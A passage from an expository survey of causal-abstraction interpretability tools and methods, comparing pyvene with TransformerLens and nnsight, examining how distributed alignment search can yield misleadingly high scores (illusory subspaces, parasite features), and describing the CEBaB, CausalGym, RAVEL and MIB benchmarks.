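The IIA is higher than the model's accuracy on the task. The two figures come from different prompts, which could explain the gap, but the rotation may also have learned to correct some of the model's mistakes. The tutorial starts with a layer and position that work, so it omits the search for them, and it doesn't include the original study's comparison with a random rotation.

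### Comparison with TransformerLens and nnsight

TransformerLens and nnsight are other libraries for working with activations. Until recently, TransformerLens had its own implementation of every model. This gave all models the same structure, so researchers could reuse their code, but adding a new model took a lot of work and could introduce errors. Larson (2026) announced in *TransformerLens 3.0* that the library now wraps the Hugging Face version of each model, as pyvene does.

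The old version of TransformerLens also adjusted a model's weights by default when loading it. This left the predictions the same but could change the activations, so a rotation learned there might not have worked in pyvene. The new version keeps the original weights unless the user asks for the adjustment.

With nnsight, users write ordinary PyTorch code that reads and changes activations as the model runs. It also connects to NDIF, a service that runs very large models on shared computers.

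| | pyvene | TransformerLens 3 | nnsight |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the user writes | A description of the intervention | Functions that act at named points in the model | PyTorch code that acts during the run |
| Easy | Swaps from several sources, trained rotations, sharing | Looking at all the activations from a run | Unusual calculations, very large models |
| Awkward | Specifying positions for many swaps at once | Learning a rotation, which needs the user's own training code | Sharing an intervention separately from its code |
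| Models | PyTorch networks of many kinds, including recurrent ones | Over 9,000 language models | PyTorch networks in general |

TransformerLens is often the easiest place to start for someone exploring a model before forming a hypothesis, because one command returns the model's predictions and all of its activations. Pyvene is more convenient once the researcher knows which swaps to make. Wu and colleagues, who developed pyvene, argued in 2024 that complex interventions in nnsight and other competing tools take too much expertise and code.

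Pyvene can be complicated to use. To make several swaps at once, users have to give the positions as nested lists, organized by intervention, then example, then token. Pyvene works with any PyTorch model, but users have to name the component they want to intervene on. Short names such as `block_output` cover common model families. For other models, users must look up the component's internal name or add the short names themselves.

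Wu and colleagues acknowledge that support for complex interventions makes pyvene less efficient, and in 2024 they still planned to improve its use of multiple processors. In the insomnia example, writing an answer took 2.7 seconds with the added vectors and 2.2 seconds without them, though Wu timed each only once. Pyvene can use nnsight to run a model but supports few interventions this way, and remote runs on NDIF are still being built. Researchers studying a model too large for their own computers are therefore better off using nnsight directly.

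### Maintenance and use

Pyvene had 800 stars and 17 open issues on September 1, 2025, according to Ecosyste.ms, a service that tracks open-source projects. One person had made about 73 percent of the 476 code changes the service counted, so the library depended heavily on a single developer.

In November 2026, the newest version of pyvene was 0.1.8. Stanford NLP's page for it on the Python Package Index, *A Library for Understanding and Improving PyTorch Models via Interventions*, still described it as "under active development". But the project had used the same words in 2025, so the description is weak evidence of recent work. The TransformerLens project has published more about its plans. Larson became its main maintainer in February 2026 and released version 3.0 in April, along with a schedule for the following year.

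Other projects still build on pyvene. One is causalab, a library from Goodfire. Pyvene was one of causalab's main dependencies in March 2026.

### Where the hypothesis comes from

A pyvene description specifies where and how to intervene, but not what the location is supposed to represent. The library makes it easy to see what happens when we replace a value, but the user must decide what should happen and which rival hypotheses would predict something else. In *A Little Guide to Causal Abstraction*, Wu likewise leaves the user to come up with the first hypothesis and any replacement for it.

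A high score can therefore come from a hypothesis that explains very little. In *Trainable Interventions* (Wu, 2023), a version of GPT-2 answers "True" or "False" to small puzzles. Wu aligns the final answer with one direction in the last layer at the last token and gets an IIA of 97.6 percent. But any model that answers correctly must have something like the answer at that point, just before its output. The result shows that we can change the answer there, but we learn almost nothing about how the model found it.

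Pyvene helps users write a hypothesis in a testable form. Its `CausalModel` class takes a list of variables, their possible values, their parents and the functions that compute them. It can then run swaps on the hypothesis and generate pairs of inputs with the predicted answers. Geiger uses it in *Intro to Distributed Alignment Search (DAS)* for the equality task with two pairs of objects. He builds a network by hand, aligns four neurons with each pair's relation, and tests 2,048 cases in which he swaps one relation or both. The network's output matches the hypothesis's prediction in every case.

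Causalab builds more of the hypothesis into the software. According to Goodfire's *Causal Abstraction for Mechanistic Interpretability*, every task has one file for its causal models, one for generating pairs of inputs and one for the token positions to test. Users can then try to locate the same variable using whole vectors, DAS, principal components, SAE features, or learned selections of neurons or features, and compare the results.

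MIB, a 2025 benchmark for interpretability methods, divides the problem in a similar way. For each variable in a given causal model, participants submit a location and a "featurizer", which re-expresses the activations there. Causalab uses the same term for its own re-expressions, though its documentation doesn't mention the benchmark. Each hypothesis in Causalab also takes work to maintain. In March 2026, Goodfire listed only the multiple-choice question task as current and marked the other three as outdated.

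## Checking whether a high score is misleading

A hypothesis can have a high interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) even if the network computes its ordinary answers in some other way. The risk is greatest when researchers learn the subspace to swap, as in distributed alignment search (DAS), because the search rewards any swap that produces the output the hypothesis predicts.

### An ignored direction joined to a dormant one

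Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how a learned subspace can create a variable instead of finding one. Their smallest example is a network that outputs its input x unchanged, using three hidden neurons:

- h₁ copies x, but its output weight is 0, so it has no effect.
- h₂ is 0 on every input, but its output weight is 2.
- h₃ copies x and has an output weight of 1, so it carries the answer.

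They call h₁ disconnected and h₂ dormant. Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5.

| What we swap | Neurons after the swap | Output |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₁ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₂ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₃ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂ | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The last swap works even though neither h₁ nor h₂ affects the output on real inputs. The two runs differ by 4 at h₁, so swapping along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂ adds 2 to each. The added 2 at h₂ raises the output by 4. IIA is 100 percent for this direction, as it is for h₃.

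Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small, using sentences that the model must complete with the name mentioned only once. Earlier research had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 pass information to later heads about whether the repeated name came first or second, and that the feed-forward part (MLP) of layer 8 contributes little. Makelov's team used DAS to find one direction for this information in that MLP and another in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output.

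The MLP has 3,072 activations but only 768 outputs, so at least three quarters of its dimensions have no effect downstream. The researchers therefore repeated each swap without the part of the direction that has no effect on the next step. They measured how much of the model's preference for the right name each swap removed. A value above 100 percent means the model preferred the wrong name on average after the swap.

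| What they swapped | Preference removed | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP layer | −8% | 0% |
| The DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its ignored part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its ignored part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The first two rows are the most suspicious. The paired sentences differed only in the order of the names, so swapping the whole layer also swapped any information it held about that order. This slightly strengthened the preference for the right answer, yet swapping a single direction inside the layer removed nearly half of that preference. Makelov and colleagues consider the direction in the residual stream genuine, and they supported this view with further tests of how later heads use it.

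Editing facts has a similar problem. Swapping a layer's activations along one direction is roughly equivalent to making a small change in the layer's weights, so an edit that makes the model say the Eiffel Tower is in Rome doesn't show that the edited layer stored the tower's location.

### The Stanford group's reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion", arguing that the test for it also flags genuine directions. They show this with h₃ in the small network. The output is 2h₂ + h₃, so the direction (0, 0, 1) splits into (0, −0.4, 0.8), which does not affect the output, and a remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Swapping along the remainder gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so h₃ appears to lose 80 percent of its effect.

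This calculation depends on leaving the remainder shorter than a unit vector. Makelov and colleagues rescale it to full length, which gives an output of 5. According to a footnote in the reply, rescaling would make h₃ look even worse, but in this network it removes the loss entirely. The conclusion still holds, because the halfway direction also gives 5 after rescaling. Without rescaling, it gives 2.6, which is better than h₃. Neither version of the test can distinguish the genuine direction from the suspicious one in this network.

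Wu and colleagues also argue more generally that inputs cause activations to vary in many directions, including some that later layers ignore, and that there is no reason to expect a genuine representation to exclude those directions. The choice of axes is also arbitrary. If we rotate the small network's hidden layer, the halfway direction can take over the role of h₃. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this, but answer that in GPT-2 such a rotation would have to mix activations from different components, such as an MLP and the residual stream. This mixing is a better reason for suspicion than the failed test, because the components compute their outputs separately.

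The two groups also disagree about the evidence from GPT-2. Wu and colleagues note that the MLP direction changed at most 4.2 percent of answers in a model that gets 91.6 percent right, and they would call that a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues prefer to measure the shift in preference because several components often share a signal. For example, three components that each removed half of the preference would together change the answer. Both measures are reasonable, but IIA was low in this experiment, so it isn't an example of a misleadingly high score. Geiger is listed as an author of both the reply and the 2024 conference version of the critique.

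### Maps that do the computing themselves

DAS can also raise IIA in a network that has not learned the algorithm. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* includes a control experiment on untrained networks, which answered the equality task at chance. DAS could not raise IIA above chance in small networks, but IIA rose once the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input, because a larger layer contains more accidental mechanisms to search through. The paper concludes that DAS "cannot construct entirely new behaviors from random structure". This is only partly reassuring for language models, because their layers have thousands of dimensions and the hypothesis often concerns a single yes-or-no property.

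A rotation is a fairly restricted map. Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that without any restriction, every algorithm for a task aligns perfectly with every network that meets five conditions:

1. The possible inputs can be listed, as sentences can.
2. Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
3. At every layer, some setting of the activations produces each possible output.
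4. The network has enough layers and neurons to place the algorithm's steps in the right order.
5. The network solves the task.

None of these conditions concerns how the network solves the task. The second condition lets the map identify the exact input from the activations, and so compute the value of any variable. A swap then produces a new combination of coordinates, often one that no real input produces. The map can send this combination back to any activations, and the third condition guarantees that some of them give the predicted output, so the map can in effect memorize the answers.

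The theorem covers swaps of values taken from real inputs, which are the swaps researchers use in practice. It doesn't show that anyone could learn such a map from a limited number of examples, so Sutter and colleagues also tested whether they could. They used reversible neural networks with up to ten layers as their flexible maps.

On the equality task, with a rotation as the map, the two relations appeared in the first layer of a trained network but not in the third. With the flexible map, IIA was close to perfect in every layer, so where the network appeared to store the relations depended on the map. In an untrained network, IIA exceeded 80 percent with the most flexible map. IIA stayed near 50 percent with every map for the hypothesis that the network stores the identity of the first object. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited size of their map.

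They then tested Pythia language models on the task of naming the person mentioned only once. The hypothesis had one variable, for the order in which the names recur. A flexible map gave almost perfect IIA in untrained models of every size. It could also align the trained 31- and 70-million-parameter models with the hypothesis, although these models never learned the task. The 410-million-parameter model began to solve the task around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map gave nearly perfect IIA from the start of training. The IIA of a rotation rose along with the model's performance.

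This last result suggests that rotations reveal something about the model. Sutter and colleagues share that intuition but say they can't justify it formally. A rotation's IIA also sometimes exceeded the model's accuracy, so the rotation may have learned part of the task too. Researchers may miss real variables if they allow only rotations, but they learn nothing from a high score if they allow any transformation. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers who used probes argued for years about a similar trade-off between a probe's accuracy and its complexity, and never settled it.

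Testing on new inputs can help reveal a misleading score if the inputs differ from the training data in the right way. The flexible maps worked on new test sentences, but IIA was low when those sentences used names absent from training. This supports the reply from Geiger, Harding and Icard that an explanation should predict behavior in new situations.

### The older argument about rocks and walls

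The theorem resembles Putnam and Searle's argument that almost everything implements almost every computation. In 1988, Putnam considered an ordinary object, such as a rock, that passes through distinct physical states. We can label the first state with the first step of any program, the second state with the second step, and so on. The rock then counts as running the program. Searle similarly claimed that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar.

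David Chalmers replied in 1996 that such labels describe only what actually happened. To run a program, a system must also be one that would have done the right thing if its state had been different, and the program's separate variables must correspond to separate parts of the system. Causal abstraction imposes both requirements, because interventions test what would have happened and constructive abstraction requires that the clusters of neurons do not overlap.

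The 2025 theorem weakens the second requirement. If a map can re-express a whole layer in any way, the "separate parts" are coordinates that the map created. The map then produces the match with the algorithm, much as the labels do in Putnam's example. The network must still keep its inputs distinct and be able to produce every output, but that doesn't mean it follows a particular algorithm.

### Parasite features

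Limiting the map to linear functions doesn't remove the problem. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) start with a language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects, as in "the key is" and "the keys are". They imagine adding one neuron that is −1 for masculine subjects and +1 for feminine ones. It has no outgoing connections, so the new model behaves exactly like the old one.

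Suppose that singular subjects have the value −0.5 along the number direction, and that the verb becomes plural above 0. The base is "the man", the source is "the woman", and we swap along the direction halfway between the gender neuron and the number direction. The two runs differ by 2 on the gender neuron, so the swap adds 1 to both the gender neuron and the value for number. The value for number rises to 0.5, which changes the verb from "is" to "are". The model never uses gender to choose the verb, but this result makes it look as if it does.

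A parasite feature combines a discriminative direction, which separates inputs into two classes, with a steering direction, which changes the output. In the small network of Makelov and colleagues, the activation along the steering direction was always 0 on real inputs. But a parasite feature can also use a steering direction that the model normally relies on, and its discriminative direction can carry information that the model uses for something else.

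Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove that a linear map can create such a feature if the two classes are far enough apart. A swap pushes the activations along the steering direction by k times the difference between source and base along the discriminative direction. A suitable k exists if:

(m + t) / 2d < g / s

- d is the distance that every input keeps from the midpoint between the classes, so inputs from different classes differ by at least 2d.
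- s is the largest difference between two inputs of the same class.
- t is the threshold beyond which the steering direction fixes the output.
- m is the largest value that any input has along the steering direction.
- g is the smallest distance between any input and the threshold.

Swaps between classes always cross the threshold if k is above the left-hand side, and swaps within a class never do if k is below the right-hand side. A general linear map can stretch the activations, so k can be chosen freely. A rotation can't stretch them, so it needs more widely separated classes (d > m + t) and a stricter limit on the variation within each class. Rotations can therefore also find parasite features, but less easily.

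The proof also depends on an unlisted assumption that the network gives the answers the algorithm predicts before any swap. The gender rule fails this condition because the model writes "the woman is" where the rule predicts "are". Swapping one feminine subject for another leaves the verb singular, so the rule would not meet the full definition of causal abstraction. Parasite features are more dangerous when the proposed algorithm correctly predicts the network's answers before any swap.

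### The carried one in Llama 3.1

Two-digit addition meets that condition. Llama 3.1 8B solves over 99 percent of such problems, and it plausibly has a variable for whether the ones digits produce a carry. If the base is 27 + 64 = 91, which has a carry, and the source is 18 + 11 = 29, which doesn't, then replacing the base's value of the variable with the source's should change the answer from 91 to 81.

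Rotations had failed to find this variable in Llama. Sutter, Yao and colleagues used a slightly more flexible map, which rotates the activations, stretches them within a single plane, and swaps one of the plane's two coordinates. It succeeded in several layers, and they ran three checks at layer 20, where it worked best.

The first check was to move problems to different points in the plane and record how the answer changed. Problems with and without a carry were clearly separated along one diagonal, but moving along the other diagonal changed the answer by +10 or −10. In contrast, for subject–verb agreement in Pythia, which is a genuine feature, inputs already lay in the region that produced their own kind of output.

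Second, the researchers removed the plane from the activations. Accuracy fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 percent, while it averaged 99.12 percent, with a spread of 0.13, when they removed random planes. The drop is slightly larger than for a typical random plane, but if Llama relied on this plane for carrying, it should have failed on many of the problems that need a carry. Other parts of the model may have compensated, so the researchers treat this result as strong evidence rather than proof that Llama doesn't rely on the plane for carrying.

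Third, they trained the same kind of map to change the answer by some other number, such as 1 or 7, whenever the carry differed. Addition doesn't work this way, but the swaps still worked at least 96.6 percent of the time for every number from 1 to 9. This is the most convincing of the three checks, because the false rules match the model's ordinary answers just as well as the carry does. The successful swaps are therefore very weak evidence that Llama uses this plane to carry. Llama may still have a variable for the carry, perhaps encoded non-linearly.

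The same map could make a sentence's topic control Llama's judgment of its sentiment. The researchers asked Llama whether sentences such as "The concert was impressive and rewarding" were positive. Copying a feature from a sentence about food made "negative" much more likely, although both sentences were positive. The training and test sentences shared no nouns or adjectives, but testing on new vocabulary did not expose this map as it did the memorizing maps in the 2025 study.

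It is less clear how often ordinary DAS finds parasite features. With the gender rule, rotations had weaker effects than the more flexible map in Pythia and Qwen2-1.5B. In GPT-2 Medium the two did about equally well, which might mean the rotations had also found a parasite, but the researchers leave this open. They also have no formal definition of when two directions are unrelated, so someone still has to judge each case using the two signs they offer: the directions concern unrelated properties of the data, and moving along one doesn't affect the threshold on the other.

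Geiger, Harding and Icard argued earlier that even a strange translation shows how to control a network in high-level terms, and their argument would apply to these features too. But such control may explain little about the network, since Llama adds almost as well without the plane.

### Unusual activations and competing algorithms

Interchange interventions copy values only from real inputs, but a swap can combine two ordinary values into an unusual set of activations. In the three-neuron network, every real input gives activations of the form (x, 0, x), but the misleading swap gives (3, 2, 1).

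Satchel Grant, Simon Jerome Han, Alexa Tartaglini and Potts (2025) call such results divergent representations. As Sutter, Yao and colleagues summarize their work, divergence is harmless if it occurs only in directions that don't affect later layers, and "pernicious" if it activates pathways that are normally inactive. Comparing the swapped activations with real ones can therefore reveal some problems, but not all, because a parasite feature may move the activations to values that are common on other inputs. In the example about gender, the swap moves a singular subject's value for number from −0.5 to 0.5, which might be normal for plural subjects. Only the gender neuron, now at 0, would look unusual.

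Maxime Méloux, Silviu Maniu and colleagues also showed in 2025 that several algorithms can fit the same network under the causal standard. This can be harmless, as when one algorithm is a coarser description of the other, which is the case with INFER and the program that memorizes pairs of nouns. It is a problem when the algorithms give conflicting accounts of which intermediate results the network computes, because a perfect score for one doesn't rule out the other.

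Wu and colleagues treat the small copying network as a case of multiple abstraction, like the calculation x − x + x, which copies x in two different ways. In their view, both descriptions are true of the network. If so, "the network computes this variable here" is a weaker claim than it sounds, because the network may equally well compute it somewhere else.

In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers should treat claims about a network's workings as statistical inferences. The title refers to a brain-scanning study that found apparent activity in a dead salmon because the usual analysis didn't correct for making many comparisons. That problem can be solved with a correction, but Méloux and colleagues think interpretability has a deeper one. For many common questions, they argue, more than one explanation fits the record of a network's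 computation, and collecting more data of the same kind wouldn't show which is right.

### Which changes of description are safe

Some differences between alignments don't matter. Two runs of DAS may find the same subspace but describe it with different axes, and swapping the whole subspace then has the same effect either way. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger, October 2026) proves exactly which changes of this kind are always safe.

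They assume that a high-level model is already an exact constructive abstraction, with each variable computed from its own block of coordinates. A change of representation preserves every abstraction built on those blocks only if it consists of two steps:

1. Re-express the coordinates within each block, in any way that loses no information.
2. Rearrange the coordinates, keeping track of which ones belong to which variable.

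Mixing information between blocks can lose the structure that shows where each variable is, even if the new description contains the same information and the matching interventions still have the right effects. Suppose two variables x₁ and x₂ are each 0 or 1, and we replace them with y₁, which is 1 if they differ and 0 otherwise, and y₂ = x₂. Setting x₁ to 0 now means setting y₁ to the current value of y₂ instead of to a fixed value. We also need both new coordinates to recover x₁, so the two variables no longer have separate blocks.

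Mixing doesn't always break an abstraction. For example, if a variable records only whether x₁ and x₂ differ, adding the same third bit to both (with 1 + 1 = 0) leaves the variable unchanged. The theorem guarantees only that every change outside the safe class breaks at least one possible abstraction.

The result from Zaghw and colleagues helps researchers compare alignments, because it means they should compare whole subspaces rather than the individual axes inside them. It doesn't help them decide whether an alignment is genuine, because it assumes a correct one to begin with. The experiment was also small. Zaghw and colleagues transferred edits with little error from one autoencoder trained on artificial data to four others, after excluding six that reconstructed the data poorly.

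### What to ask of a high score

No single check catches every problem, so it helps to know what each one can miss.

| Ask for | Warning sign | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| IIA on inputs with new names, words or numbers | A large drop from the training inputs | Parasite features, which can work on new vocabulary |
| The same search on an untrained copy of the network | IIA well above chance | Parasites that use something the network learned, such as how to change a sum by 10 |
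| The same search for a nonsense rule | The nonsense scores about as well as the hypothesis | Little, if the rule is well chosen |
| Accuracy after removing the subspace, compared with random subspaces of the same size | No more harm than from a random subspace | Variables with a second copy, or whose loss other parts make up for |
| Scores for rival hypotheses | A rival does equally well | Rivals that nobody thought of |
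| A stated limit on the map, with results for simpler maps | Success only with the most flexible map | Variables that the network really does encode in a complicated way |

The nonsense rule needs the most thought. It should match the network's ordinary answers and differ from the hypothesis only in what it predicts after a swap, as the rules for changing a sum by 1 or 7 did. A rule that contradicts the ordinary answers, like the one about gender, is a weaker control because a simple accuracy check would already rule it out.

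The Alpaca study used a random rotation as a control. A low score for that control shows that the subspace DAS learned scores higher than an arbitrary one. But DAS might find a subspace that scores just as high in a network that has learned nothing, and only running DAS on an untrained network can test that.

Most of these checks require little more than another training run. Training a map for one layer on a single graphics processor took 95 minutes for the carry in Llama and two minutes for the gender rule in Pythia.

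## Comparing methods on benchmarks

To compare methods, researchers need to run them on the same tasks and models and score them the same way. Between 2022 and 2025, members of the Stanford group and their collaborators published four benchmarks for this purpose. The earliest, CEBaB, scores predictions about how something in the world, such as the quality of a restaurant's food, affects a model's output. CausalGym, RAVEL and MIB test how well a method finds the activations that carry a variable.

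### CEBaB: the effect of better food or worse service

A restaurant with good food may also have good service, so comparing ordinary reviews can't show how much each affects a model's judgment. Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022), in *CEBaB*, therefore paid people to rewrite reviews, changing one aspect and keeping everything else the same. They started with 2,299 reviews from the booking website OpenTable and ended with 15,089 texts. Each edit made the food, service, ambiance or noise positive, negative or unmentioned. For example, one person took "The food was average, but the service was terrible" and made the food "above average". Five people rated each version, and the most common rating rose from two stars to three.

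The benchmark tests explanations of a classifier that predicts a review's star rating. The classifier outputs a list of five probabilities, and the true effect of an edit is the output for the edited review minus the output for the original. An explanation method has to predict this effect without access to the edited review.

Suppose an edit changes the output from (0.1, 0.7, 0.2, 0, 0) to (0, 0.3, 0.6, 0.1, 0). The true effect is (−0.1, −0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0). If a method predicts (0, −0.2, 0.2, 0, 0), it gets three error scores:

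- **Overall:** the distance between the two lists, here 0.32.
- **Direction:** one minus the cosine of the angle between them, here 0.03.
- **Size:** the difference between their lengths, here 0.30.

The prediction points almost exactly the right way but is only half as large as it should be.

A faithful explanation of a classifier should report the effect on that classifier, which can differ from the effect on people. Changing the service from negative to positive raised people's ratings by 0.98 stars on average, but it raised a BERT-based classifier's ratings by 1.42 stars.

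Abraham and colleagues compared six published methods with a simple baseline. The baseline finds another real review that seems to have the aspects the edited review would have, and uses the classifier's output for that real review. The table shows the errors for BERT (lower is better).

| Method | Overall | Direction | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Baseline | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.44 |
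| S-Learner | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| INLP | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| CONEXP | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| TCAV | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| CausaLM | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| ConceptSHAP | 1.25 | 1.11 | 0.56 |

None of the six beat the baseline on all three measures. S-Learner, which fits a simple formula from the four aspects to the classifier's output, had the smallest overall error. INLP, which erases a concept from the activations, was slightly better on direction. TCAV, which measures how sensitive the output is to a concept's direction in the activations, did no better than random guessing on direction. The comparison is uneven because the baseline and S-Learner use the intended change as an input, while TCAV and ConceptSHAP are not given its direction, such as whether the food is supposed to get better or worse.

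### Causal proxy models

The Stanford group soon improved on these scores by training a copy of the classifier to predict the effects. In *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (2022), Wu, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues trained the copy to match the original classifier on ordinary reviews and to predict its output for an edited review without seeing the edited text.

The researchers built two versions of the copy. In the first, a special token at the end of the review specifies the change to simulate, such as making the opinion of the food negative. The second uses interchange intervention training (IIT) and reserves a block of activations for each aspect of the review. To simulate the same change, the researchers replace the food block with the one from another review that criticizes the food. The copy must then give the output that the original classifier gives for the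 edited review.

For BERT, both versions had an overall error of 0.45, compared with 0.74 for the best earlier method. They learned from 19,684 pairs of reviews from the rewriting exercise, which the earlier methods had not used. But S-Learner's error fell only from 0.74 to 0.73 with the same data, so the gain came mostly from how the proxies used the pairs. The quality of the pairs also mattered, since the first version's error rose to 0.63 when the researchers replaced the human edits with different reviews that had the right labels.

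A much simpler approach performed almost as well. The researchers asked GPT-3 to rewrite the review and ran the classifier on the result. For a classifier based on an LSTM, an older kind of network, the overall error was 0.49, lower than the IIT version's 0.54. This approach gives no account of the network's internal steps, so a method can score well on CEBaB without one.

For the same reason, CEBaB scores don't distinguish the two proxies, although only the IIT version has a known location for each aspect. Wu and colleagues examined these locations separately by tracing which words affected the output through each block. In one review, "loud" stood out in the noise block, and "friendly" and "waiter" in the service block, though "delicious" wrongly appeared there too.

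These blocks are in the copy, so they don't show where the original classifier represents noise or service. Wu and colleagues suggest deploying the copy in place of the original, because it rates reviews about as accurately. The copy also predicts its own responses better than it predicts the original's. For the LSTM, the error of the IIT version fell from 0.54 to 0.42 when it predicted its own responses.

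### CausalGym: changing the grammar of a sentence from inside

The next benchmark, *CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024), measures what happens when researchers change the original network's activations. It contains 29 grammar tasks, 28 of them adapted from an existing test of language models. Each task consists of pairs of sentence openings that differ in one feature. For example, "The author near the senators" should continue with "is", and "The authors near the senators" with "are".

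Each method has to find a single direction in the activations that carries the feature. The researchers then copy the value along that direction from one sentence to the other and measure how the model's preference changes. If the base is the singular sentence, the score is:

log( P(is) before / P(are) before × P(are) after / P(is) after )

Suppose the model gives "is" a probability of 0.8 and "are" 0.1 before the swap, and 0.2 and 0.6 after it. The score is log(8 × 3), or about 3.2. A swap with no effect scores 0. The score can be positive even if the model's answer doesn't change. If the swap only moved the probabilities to 0.6 and 0.3, the score would be about 1.4, but the model would still prefer "is". The score also has no upper limit, so a swap can score higher by making the model more certain of "are" than a real plural subject would.

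For each layer, Arora and colleagues took the word position with the highest score, then averaged over layers and tasks. They tested Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In the largest model, distributed alignment search (DAS) averaged 9.95, so a typical swap changed the odds by a factor of about 21,000. A linear probe averaged 3.42, a factor of about 31.

The benchmark includes control tasks to test whether DAS owes part of its lead to its flexibility. These keep the sentences but replace the two continuations with unrelated words. In the gender task, for example, "he" becomes "dog" and "she" becomes "give". English has no rule that connects a subject's gender to these words, so a method that succeeds here must be creating the connection itself. Selectivity is the score on the real task minus the score on the control task. It can exceed the real task's score because the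 control score can be negative.

| Method, on Pythia-6.9B | Score | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| DAS | 9.95 | 2.48 |
| Linear probe | 3.42 | 3.79 |
| Difference between the class averages | 2.91 | 2.85 |
| k-means clustering | 1.87 | 1.54 |
| First principal component | 1.81 | 1.50 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| Random direction | 0.01 | 0.02 |

DAS fell from first place to third. Arora and colleagues conclude that much of its advantage comes from access to the model's outputs during training.

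Selectivity is also biased, because only DAS can learn the control task. A probe learns to separate masculine from feminine subjects, and renaming the two classes "dog" and "give" doesn't change which sentences belong to which class. So the probe finds the same direction in both tasks and loses little when the control score is subtracted. Its high selectivity shows that its direction has a specific effect, but it doesn't show that a probe trained to produce "dog" and "give" would have failed.

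The methods' results agreed more on where a feature matters than on how much it matters. Arora and colleagues used both DAS and probes to study how Pythia-1B learns that "any" can follow "No athlete that loved the ministers has landed" but not "The athlete that loved the ministers has landed". After 1,000 training steps, the information went almost directly from the first word to the end. By step 2,000 it also passed through "has", and by step 3,000 through "that". Both methods largely identified the same words, so this finding depends less on the choice of method than the scores do.

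### RAVEL: changing the country but not the language

The two sentences in a CausalGym pair differ in only one feature, so copying the entire activation vector would change the right feature. The benchmark does not penalize a direction that also carries other information. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) added such a penalty by testing several attributes of the same entity. Its dataset covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. Each of the 3,552 cities has a country, language, continent, timezone, latitude and longitude.

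The benchmark score, as used in the HyperDAS experiments, is the average of two success rates. The *cause* score is the share of swaps that change the target attribute correctly, and the *isolation* score is the share that leave the other attributes unchanged. If a method swaps in Tokyo's continent, the answer to "Paris is in the continent of" should become "Asia", but the answer to "People in Paris speak" should stay "French". A method that changes the continent correctly 80 percent of the time and preserves the other attributes 60 percent of the time scores 70.

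Huang and colleagues tested Llama2-7B, using only prompts that it answers correctly. They held out either entities or prompts for the test. They also introduced a multi-task version of DAS, whose training penalizes swaps that change another attribute.

| Method | Trained on | New entities | New prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap of the whole vector | nothing | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Principal components | activations | 39.5 | 39.1 |
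| Sparse autoencoder (SAE) | activations | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Adversarial probe | attribute labels | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| Selected neurons | swaps | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| Selected neurons, multi-task | swaps | 53.7 | 53.9 |
| DAS | swaps | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| DAS, multi-task | swaps | 60.1 | 65.6 |

A method that changes nothing gets a final score of about 50, because its cause score is near 0 and its isolation score is 100. Principal components and the SAE scored below this baseline, and selected neurons scored barely above it.

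All five methods that used attribute labels or swaps had trouble separating a city's country from its language, and its latitude from its longitude, though they could separate language from continent. Because all five had trouble with the same pairs, Llama2-7B may not store these attributes separately. But the researchers searched only for neurons or linear subspaces, and only at the last token of the entity's name, so the attributes might still be separable elsewhere or in another form.

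Results also depended on the layer. With multi-task DAS, isolation for a city's country rose from about 50 percent at layer 8 to 80 percent at layer 16. A swap at layer 8 could change the country but often changed other attributes too.

A high score shows that a method can edit one attribute without changing the others on the list. It doesn't show how the neural network found the attribute, because the high-level model only looks up a stored fact.

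### MIB: finding a circuit

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) brought together two kinds of research that had usually used separate tests. One track evaluates methods for finding the connections that make up a task's circuit, and the other evaluates methods for locating the variables of a given algorithm in a network. Both tracks have a public leaderboard and a private test set, which for some tasks contains names or objects absent from the public data.

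The tasks include arithmetic, answering multiple-choice questions, and completing a sentence with the name that has appeared in it only once. The models range in size from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B, which is far smaller than today's leading systems.

To test a circuit, the researchers replace the activations of everything outside it with those from another input. They measure how strongly the network then prefers the right answer to the other input's answer. Suppose the preference is 4 in the full network, −4 when they replace everything, and 2 when they keep only the circuit. The circuit's faithfulness is the share of the gap that it recovers:

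(2 − (−4)) ÷ (4 − (−4)) = 0.75

A method could improve its faithfulness score by including more connections in the circuit. Mueller and colleagues therefore measure faithfulness at ten sizes, from 0.1 percent of the connections to all of them, and calculate two summary scores. One is the area under the faithfulness curve, which is largest for circuits that perform the task well. The other is the area between the curve and 1, which is smallest for circuits that behave like the full network. A circuit with a faithfulness of 1.2 improves the first score but worsens the second. Faithfulness can exceed 1 when the method leaves out parts of the network that work against the right answer.

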